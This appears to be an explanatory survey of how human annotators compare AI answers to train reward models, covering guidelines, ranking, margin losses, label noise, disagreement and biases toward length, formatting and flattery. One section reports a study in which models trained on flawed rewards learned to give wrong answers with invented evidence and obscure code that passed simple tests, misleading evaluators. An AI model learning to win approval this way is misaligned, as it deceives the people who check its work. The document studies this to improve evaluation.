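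Selecting by embedding avoids judging quality directly, but it still depends on how the embedding measures similarity. Random selection has no such bias, and it performed respectably for reward models in tests by Melikidze and colleagues. A developer could therefore send annotators a small random sample of the discarded pairs along with the selected ones. If people have clear preferences on many pairs that the filter rejected as equal, or often choose the answer it graded lower, the filter is removing information that the reward model needs.

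## How annotators compare answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for a set of comparisons that Nvidia commissioned from Scale AI. In one worked example, the prompt is to list four actions that can increase oxygen emission, using lower-case letters starting from d. The annotator sees two answers, labelled only Response 1 and Response 2. Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. Response 2 uses capital letters and recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen. The correct verdict is that Response 1 is much better, and the annotator adds a written reason that points out Response 2's capital letters and factual errors.

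The guidelines rank following the instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators should look up facts they are unsure about and prefer an answer that challenges a false assumption in the question. They may call an answer "slightly better" only if both answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If they see no other difference, they should choose the shorter answer. They can't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they can reject both answers. For example, if two answers give the time in Singapore as 8 pm and 10 pm when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, there is no point in choosing between them, because the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day.

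Annotators should not know which model wrote an answer, since they might favour a name they trust, and the answers should appear in random order. In Nvidia's data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers, or annotators may have favoured the answer they read last. Even if annotators have that bias, random ordering keeps it from helping one model more than another.

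### Instructions on helpfulness, truth and harm

OpenAI found the roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Those who passed the screening tests described earlier went through training. The researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that proved confusing.

It is unclear how much the screening mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second, untested group from the same two sources. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did, and agreed with one another slightly more often. However, the researchers had designed the tests largely to find people who would recognise harmful content, and an overall preference rate is a poor measure of that ability.

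The published instructions, which come from the final evaluations, define three criteria. A helpful answer addresses what the user meant to ask, even if they phrased it badly, and doesn't ramble. It also allows for users outside the United States, for whom "football" is probably not American football. A truthful summary contains only information from the original text. If a user asks why someone went to prison when that person never did, a truthful answer corrects the mistake. A harmless answer avoids abuse, bad real-world advice, and sexual or violent content that nobody requested.

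These criteria can conflict. In these evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. Annotators could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

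*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta avoided some of these conflicts by having annotators judge helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. The engineers then trained one reward model for each. In the safety tasks, annotators also recorded which answers were safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. The engineers left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

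### Ranking several answers at once

For each prompt, InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers instead of labelling pairs directly, with ties where two seemed equally good. The reward model learned from this ranking. Before ranking the answers, annotators graded each one separately from 1 to 7 and answered about ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. An earlier question about whether an answer was potentially harmful was dropped because annotators had to guess how someone would use the text.

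A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each answer can be paired with K − 1 others, and K(K − 1) is halved because it counts every pair twice.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Answers to read in one ranking | Answers to read if each pair is a separate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 72 |

The annotator also reads the prompt once instead of 6 or 36 times, and doesn't have to compare every pair. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will presumably prefer A to C, so an efficient sorting method needs at most 5 comparisons for four answers and 19 for nine. OpenAI obtained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs from 33,207 training prompts, before dropping ties.

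A drawback of taking pairs from a ranking is that one mistake can make several of them wrong. If an annotator misses a serious error and puts the worst of nine answers first, 8 of the 36 pairs are wrong.

Overlap between pairs also explains the overfitting described earlier, which occurred when the researchers shuffled them. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so the reward model could adjust its weights to the same answer eight times in a single pass through the data. With one prompt's pairs kept together, a single update covers them all:

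loss for one prompt = −(sum over all pairs of log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)) ÷ (K(K − 1)/2)

Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Keeping the pairs together also reduces computation, because the network scores each of the nine answers once instead of scoring two answers for each of 36 pairs.

For Llama 2, Meta had annotators compare two answers at a time, mainly to cover as many different prompts as possible. The annotator wrote a prompt, and two versions of the model answered it at different temperatures. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way. Each comparison took more work than a pair derived from a ranking, but a mistake in one did not affect others.

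Annotators can also supply other kinds of judgement:

| Form of judgement | Work for the annotator | What training receives |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | Reading a prompt and two answers | One pair |
| Choice with strength | One more decision | One pair with a margin or weight |
| Ranking of K answers | Keeping K answers in mind | Up to K(K − 1)/2 overlapping pairs |
| Separate ratings | Grading every answer on a consistent scale | A target score for each answer |
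| Written reason | Explaining the verdict in a few sentences | Text for a model to imitate |

### How much better one answer is

A plain choice produces the same label whether the rejected answer has a misplaced comma or a dangerous mistake. Llama 2's annotators therefore also recorded whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta's engineers built this into training by subtracting a margin, m, from the difference in scores:

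loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. *Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. On new pairs, the model agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible.

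Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared this margin with a simpler method, which multiplies the ordinary loss by m, where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Multiplying by 3 is roughly like including the pair three times. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes two scores apart when the chosen answer is already ahead by 1 or 4.

| Loss | Label | Push when ahead by 1 | Push when ahead by 4 |
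|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin | Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Margin | Much better | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Multiplied | Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Multiplied | Much better | 0.81 | 0.05 |

With a margin of 3, training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the chosen answer already scores much higher. Multiplying the loss gives strong preferences more influence without requiring a particular gap. On RewardBench, the reward model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7, while those trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. The multiplied loss may not improve the policy, since policies trained directly by DPO with the three versions all scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard.

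Annotators may not need to state how strongly they prefer an answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to infer this from how many annotators agreed or how quickly each one chose. Because some people read more slowly than others, the method compares response times only within one annotator's work. It also uses only the order of those times, so a choice that took 60 seconds counts as weaker than one that took 20, but not as three times weaker.

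Suppose all four annotators preferred the chosen answer in one pair, and three of four did so in another. Let g₁ and g₂ be the reward model's score gaps for these pairs. The method trains the model to maximise

e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

The result is 0.42 if g₁ is 1.7 and g₂ is 0.5, and 0.17 if the two values are swapped. Training therefore favours a wider gap for the unanimous pair, and the 1s in the formula make it favour positive gaps for both pairs. With only one pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

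Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair. Using agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points, and the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, though each pair had four labels. The method makes better use of repeated labels that a project already has, but these results don't show that collecting four labels on one pair is better than collecting one label on each of four pairs.

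Response times did not help. MultiPref's annotators also answered other questions and explained their choices, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took. Using the annotators' stated strength of preference, recorded as "slight" or "clear", raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Nvidia's labels may have been more useful because each one averaged several people's judgments on a finer scale.

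### Ratings and written reasons

Before comparing two answers, Nvidia's annotators rated each one on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. This let Wang, Bukharin and colleagues train reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers. A model trained on ratings learns to predict them by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual rating.

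The best model trained on ratings alone used only the helpfulness grades and scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The best model trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7, so neither form of judgement had a meaningful advantage. Training on ratings first and comparisons second raised the score to 93.7, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. When two answers had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

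Annotators in this experiment graded each answer on five qualities before choosing, so it provides limited evidence about comparisons made without grading. Grading makes annotators examine each answer closely. A project that collected only choices would save that effort, but the choices might be less careful.

Ratings also produce scores with a fixed meaning. On Nvidia's scale, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can keep every reference answer that scores above 3. Scores from a model trained on comparisons have no fixed scale, and those from Nvidia's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

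Annotators explained each choice in about four sentences, but training on these explanations did not improve the reward model. A model that learned to write an explanation before its verdict scored 88.1, while a similar model that learned only the verdict scored 90.0. This was a weak test of the explanations' value, because there were only about 6,600 tasks and annotators had almost no guidance on how to write the explanations. Longer explanations also make a reward model much slower, since it may have to generate hundreds of words for each comparison. The explanations still help people check the labels.

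### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

Professional work is harder to compare, because a long document can be precise in one part and careless in another. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting an email to a client or finding weaknesses in a motion. The tasks and their rubrics came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Experts had written a rubric for each task that gave points for good features and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms and volunteered their time, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Their median experience was 10 years.

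Lawyers have no agreed measure of legal quality to check their judgments against, so the researchers built differences in quality into the answers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an excellent, good or intermediate level in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level, then either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

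| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order, from individual judgements | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgements matched the intended order, and −1 means they reversed it. Comparisons gave correlations close to 1 even though individual lawyers were often wrong, because each result pooled the judgements of 11 to 23 lawyers. If 17 people each have an independent 66.9% chance of being right, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores helps less if the rubric gives no points for the qualities that distinguish the answers. Answers from different levels received the same number of points on about three-quarters of individual criteria.

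The judgements took 242 hours, excluding 56 judgements recorded as taking over half an hour. Yang and colleagues valued the work at about $48,500, at $1,000 an hour for lawyers at the firms and $125 for the others, although much of it was unpaid. Comparing two answers took about 40% as long as scoring one with a rubric, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Comparing all 15 pairs among six answers would take about 29 minutes, roughly as long as scoring the six with a rubric. With more than six answers, comparisons save time only if the developer leaves some pairs out.

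Length accounts for much of the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers. Excellent answers were about twice as long as intermediate ones, and choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with these new versions. They preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of the pairs, down from 70.3%.

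To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of other differences:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions, and the new versions may have been better as well as longer. Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

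The intended order may also be a poor guide to quality. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed with it in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years agreed with it in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have taken less care, or they may have valued different things. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo can be thorough but unclear. All the tasks came from US commercial practice, and other rubrics might have done better. The researchers did not train reward models on the two kinds of judgement, so the results apply to evaluation, not training.

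Rubrics have advantages that this test did not measure. If a lawyer prefers one brief to another, the choice alone doesn't show what is wrong with the weaker one. A rubric score shows which criteria lost it points, so a colleague can check them and an engineer can see what to improve. Annotators can also use a rubric when they have only one answer. Yang and colleagues suggest having annotators use a rubric as a guide while they compare answers.

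### Catching bad labels

Developers usually begin quality control with trial tasks, like those in OpenAI's screening. After hiring, they can keep testing annotators by mixing in pairs that experts have already judged and tracking how often each annotator agrees with the experts.

A handful of these items is not enough to separate good annotators from poor ones. Suppose a good annotator gets 75% right and a poor one 60%, and the developer dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 13 out of 20. This rule would dismiss about 10% of the good annotators and keep about 42% of the poor ones. With 100 items and a pass mark of 68, the figures fall to about 4% and 6%, but every annotator then judges 100 pairs that produce no new data. The items also need a clear winner, so they are better at detecting carelessness than poor judgement on close pairs.

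Differences between suppliers can matter as much as differences between individuals. When Meta bought written answers for Llama 2 from several vendors and platforms, the models trained on them performed very differently. Its engineers also compared 180 of the answers by hand with answers the model had generated.

Having several people judge the same pair of answers catches mistakes that testing the annotators would not predict. Nvidia had three to five people score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if those three scores spanned more than 2 points. A pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped, because the closest three scores run from −1 to 3. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to 0, such as one scored −1, −1 and 1. The first rule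 removed about 10% of pairs and the second about 22%, leaving 7,118. Each remaining pair therefore required roughly four to seven judgements, counting those spent on discarded pairs.

Adjudication is an alternative to discarding a disputed pair. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media platform RedNote uses it to check the AI judges that score its search answers. One group of annotators sees only the question and the answer, as a user would. Another group also sees the AI judge's reasoning and the evidence it cited. This helps them catch false claims that sound plausible, but it may also lead them to trust the judge too much. When the groups' scores conflict, senior experts decide, and their decisions help settle the standard for later cases.

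If an annotator is unreliable, the developer also has to decide what to do with their existing labels. One check is to leave out each annotator in turn and see whether the results change. When Yang and colleagues did this, the share of comparisons in the intended order stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no single lawyer had much influence. In a project with only five annotators, one unreliable annotator would affect the results far more.

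Disagreeing with colleagues is weak evidence that an annotator is unreliable, since a lone dissenter is sometimes right. Written reasons help reviewers tell when, so they can dismiss an annotator who repeatedly describes things that are not in the answers and keep one who gives a sound reason for an unusual choice.

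## Why answer quality is hard to judge

People who compare the same two answers often disagree, and a person who repeats a comparison a few days later often changes their choice. The table gives agreement rates from five projects. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. In the other projects, people chose between two texts. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. The chat replies come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for which Anthropic's annotators talked to a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. The last row comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their first choices.

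| Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts, for positive tone or as a summary | Researchers with each other | about 60% |
| Best of four texts, for positive tone | Researchers with annotators | 38% |
| Best of four summaries | Researchers with annotators | 46% |
| Better of two Reddit summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| Better of two answers to InstructGPT prompts | Annotators with each other | 72.6% |
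| Better of two chat replies | Researchers with annotators | about 63% |
| Better of two answers to one's own question | Each person with their earlier choice | 68.0% |

The tasks differ too much for these rates to show which project had the best annotators. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 pairs, some about helpfulness and some about harm, and its researchers suspected this sample was unusually hard.

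Even within a single project, how often judges agree depends heavily on how hard the comparison is. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weak model and the other from a Reddit user. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, which is the kind of comparison a reward model has to make during policy training. In cases they had discussed with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

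In the retest, people preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called strong, but only 58.6% of the slight ones. With so few people and comparisons, these percentages are rough.

### What 72% agreement means

Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that each annotator picks it with the same probability a, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

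agreement rate = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 72% implies that each annotator is right with probability a, where a is about 0.83. A majority vote of three annotators is then right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or 0.92. If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, the majority should agree with the researcher in 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of cases. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, up from 72% for single annotators.

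The match is some evidence for the assumptions. If everyone instead recognised the winner in 44% of pairs and guessed on the other 56%, two annotators would still agree 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 72% of the time. But taking a majority of three would not raise that figure, because the majority of three random guesses is as random as a single guess. The rise to 77% suggests that annotators lean towards the same answer even on many pairs where they disagree.

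However, "right" in this calculation only means choosing the answer that most annotators would choose, which may not be the better one. If all annotators favour the longer answer, they will often agree, and a majority vote will make their shared mistake more consistent.

Wrong labels also limit the accuracy that a test can show. If a reward model ranks a share m of pairs correctly and the test labels are right with probability a, then

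measured accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)

If 83% of the labels are correct (a = 0.83), a perfect reward model would agree with only 83% of them. Improving a model from 85% to 90% correct would raise its measured accuracy from 73.1% to 76.4%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of their annotators' choices, about as well as one of those annotators could have predicted another's.

### Where the disagreement comes from

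*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, sorts the causes by whether they lie in the material, the task or the annotators. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to find. In the retest, 151 of the 972 main judgements were discarded because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But attentive annotators disagree too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different prompt, which annotators rated lower more than 97% of the time.

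Annotators may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer, or the time to look things up. Anthropic told its annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the annotators often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Hosking and colleagues' annotators agreed less on whether an answer contained a factual error, which takes work to check, than on whether it was a refusal. Their agreement scores were 0.64 and 0.94 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement.

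Answers about long texts are even harder to judge. In one of the experiments described below, people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. Reading the whole passage would take most people about 15 minutes, so they had to skim it or trust the answer.

Other disagreements concern values. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset about harmful answers, researchers had to discard a large part of their preference rankings because they and their annotators disagreed about what counted as harmless. They disagreed about sensitive topics such as gun control, and about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct. The researchers blamed their criteria for being too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed them.

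A prompt may have no single best answer. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers her worries about both the dress and the bridal party, but wrongly claims that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate, but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four of the seven annotators chose the first summary. All seven may have read both carefully but weighed accuracy against coverage differently.

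### When preferences diverge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, estimated how common each cause is. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged every pair. Annotators preferred different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and assigned one or more causes to each. The table omits two causes that they found in 5% of cases or fewer.

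| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

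When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer lists six considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A labeller could reasonably prefer either answer. When a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server in the first person and the other imitates its command line. Both are sensible readings of the request.

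Errors played a part in at most a quarter of these disagreements, so better fact-checking alone would not resolve most of them. These causes are uncertain, though, because the researchers assigned them themselves and agreed with each other only moderately. They may also have named length too often, since a difference in length is easy to see in a pair of answers even when something else decided the choice.

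The retest is another reason not to attribute all disagreement to taste, because differences in taste between people cannot explain why one person chooses differently three days later. By the formula above, someone who agrees with their own earlier choices 68% of the time picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time.

Developers could distinguish random mistakes from lasting differences between people by having them judge the same pairs twice, then measuring how often they agree with themselves and with each other. If random mistakes were the only cause of disagreement, the two rates would be the same. If people repeated their own choices 85% of the time but matched other people's only 70% of the time, the gap would reflect lasting differences between them.

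### Preferences formed on the spot

Some annotators may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to survey research from 1964, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form a preference from whatever catches their attention. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

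In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators remember what they chose. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They did not report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases.

One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

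The 91% figure is not the share of labels that are wrong, because real projects don't switch the answers. Participants also had no reason to distrust the page and could no longer see both answers. The experiment still weakens the case for treating a written reason as proof of a careful choice, because participants' explanations were as long for choices they had not made as for their real ones. Participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than guessing.

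### Length, confidence, formatting and flattery

Checking a claim can take minutes, but annotators can see at a glance how long, tidy or confident an answer is. Those who use these features as shortcuts will often be right, since a good answer may well be thorough and clearly organised. The shortcuts become less reliable when a policy learns to produce long, tidy or confident answers that aren't good.

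To study the effect of confidence, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer with either authority or caution, and hid these instructions from the annotators. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each type for errors. Annotators missed some factual errors in all types of answer, and missed more in the confident ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts may be biased.

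People also gave factual errors little weight in their overall ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating far more than getting a fact wrong. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score a confident mistake higher than an honest "I don't know".

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature, such as structure, padding or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. When they added structure, reward models trained on the data preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

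People also tended to prefer the structured versions, so a reward model that favours lists is not necessarily wrong. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features the researchers tested, answers with more of a feature tended to be slightly less preferred by people (a correlation of −0.12) but to get higher reward-model scores (+0.36). Reward models can thus amplify a mild tendency in the labels.

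The researchers reduced the problem by adding pairs in which the padded or vague version was the rejected answer. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is still high.

The evidence that annotators prefer flattery is weaker than often assumed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 23 features of the answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Other things being equal, annotators somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful answers.

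Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished flattery from agreeing with a user who is right. They had an AI model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

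Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers suggest that Arena voters choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators think more about values. The preference for flattery therefore seems to depend heavily on who the judges are and what they are asked to do. Even harmless data could train a reward model to reward agreement in general if the users in it are mostly right.

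### Wrong answers that persuade

Annotators' mistakes matter more once a policy trains on their approval, because the policy can learn to produce the answers they misjudge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs.

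For the reading task, the researchers trained the policy against two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy when its programs passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

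The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for a reading question and 10 for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
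|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. In the second row, they did worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

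After training, the reading model's wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's code was tangled and hard to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically tried. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models improved and their output misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused the problem.

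Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs caused much of the effect. During training, the code cut the passages to 482 tokens, which was usually too little to answer the question, and it gave the reward models no passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and neither reward model could identify correct answers. With full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose along with the reward.

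They repeated only the first of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. They also changed several things at once. When they kept the new setup but again shortened the passages for the policy and hid them from the reward model, accuracy was much lower. It still did not fall during training as it had in the original, so the missing text cannot explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues replied that shortening passages is common in practice, and that they hid the passage to imitate people who have no time to check it.

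The human results still show that people can become much worse at spotting errors when a policy trains on a reward that cannot detect those errors, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in well-designed training. As a practical safeguard, the reply also suggests giving the reward model all the material it needs to check an answer.

### What helps people judge better

Greater expertise doesn't necessarily make people agree more about which answer is better. On one set of Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with trained annotators 77% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Expertise helps most when an answer contains something that can be checked, but it can't settle whether a summary should put accuracy before coverage. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found errors that their annotators had missed.

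Extra time should help for the same reason. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while single evaluators with three minutes were wrong over 40% of the time even before training. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit by itself, so part of that gap probably comes from pooling several people's judgements.

Discussion produces the most agreement, about 95% among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. That figure may overstate the benefit of discussion, since people who talk can settle on a shared mistake or defer to whoever is most confident. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a similar problem in checking annotators' work. Its researchers accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample, but warned that requiring complete agreement could add their own biases to the data. Discussion is probably most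 useful early on, when it can expose unclear instructions before annotators label thousands of pairs.

AI-written critiques are meant to make checking faster. If an answer supports its conclusion with an invented quotation from a long passage, a model given the passage can flag the quotation, and the annotator can confirm with a quick search that it isn't there instead of reading everything. Other aids include splitting a task into smaller parts, generating tests for a program and having two models argue opposite sides.

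Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where people need the most help. A critique can also be wrong, and an annotator who doesn't have time to check the answer may not have time to check the critique either. If developers trained the critic on annotators' approval, it too could learn to be convincing when wrong. Critiques are safest when they point to something a person can check quickly, such as a missing quotation or a failed test.

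### Noise or information

If disagreement is noise, it makes sense to average it out by taking majority votes, dropping disputed pairs and collecting more labels. Several results support this view. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators whose labels it was trained on did, presumably because it had averaged out individual mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that noisy labels still carried useful information. Their reward model became less accurate when they left out low-confidence labels, and leaving out annotators with poor agreement didn't help.

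Random labelling mistakes mainly shrink the gap between scores. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model learns a score gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, only 62% favour A and the gap falls to 0.49, but A still ranks first.

A test that checks only which answer scores higher can therefore miss the damage done by wrong labels. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's data, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Flipping 16% halved its average score gap, while a larger model withstood 33%. Scores also depended more on answer length as the labels became noisier. Flipping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs did much more harm than flipping those of the clearest 30%. Real annotators would get only some of the close pairs wrong, so the harm in practice should be smaller.

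If disagreement reflects real differences between people, a majority vote discards information the developer needs. Suppose 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one. Training on the majority label alone teaches the reward model that users always prefer the short answer. Training on every label preserves the split by teaching the model to score the short answer log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.

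Even then, the policy may give nearly all users the answer that the majority prefers. Under the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies the odds of the short answer over the other by e^(0.41/β). If the two answers started out equally likely and β = 0.1, the policy ends up favouring the short one by about 58 to 1, although 40% of users wanted the other.

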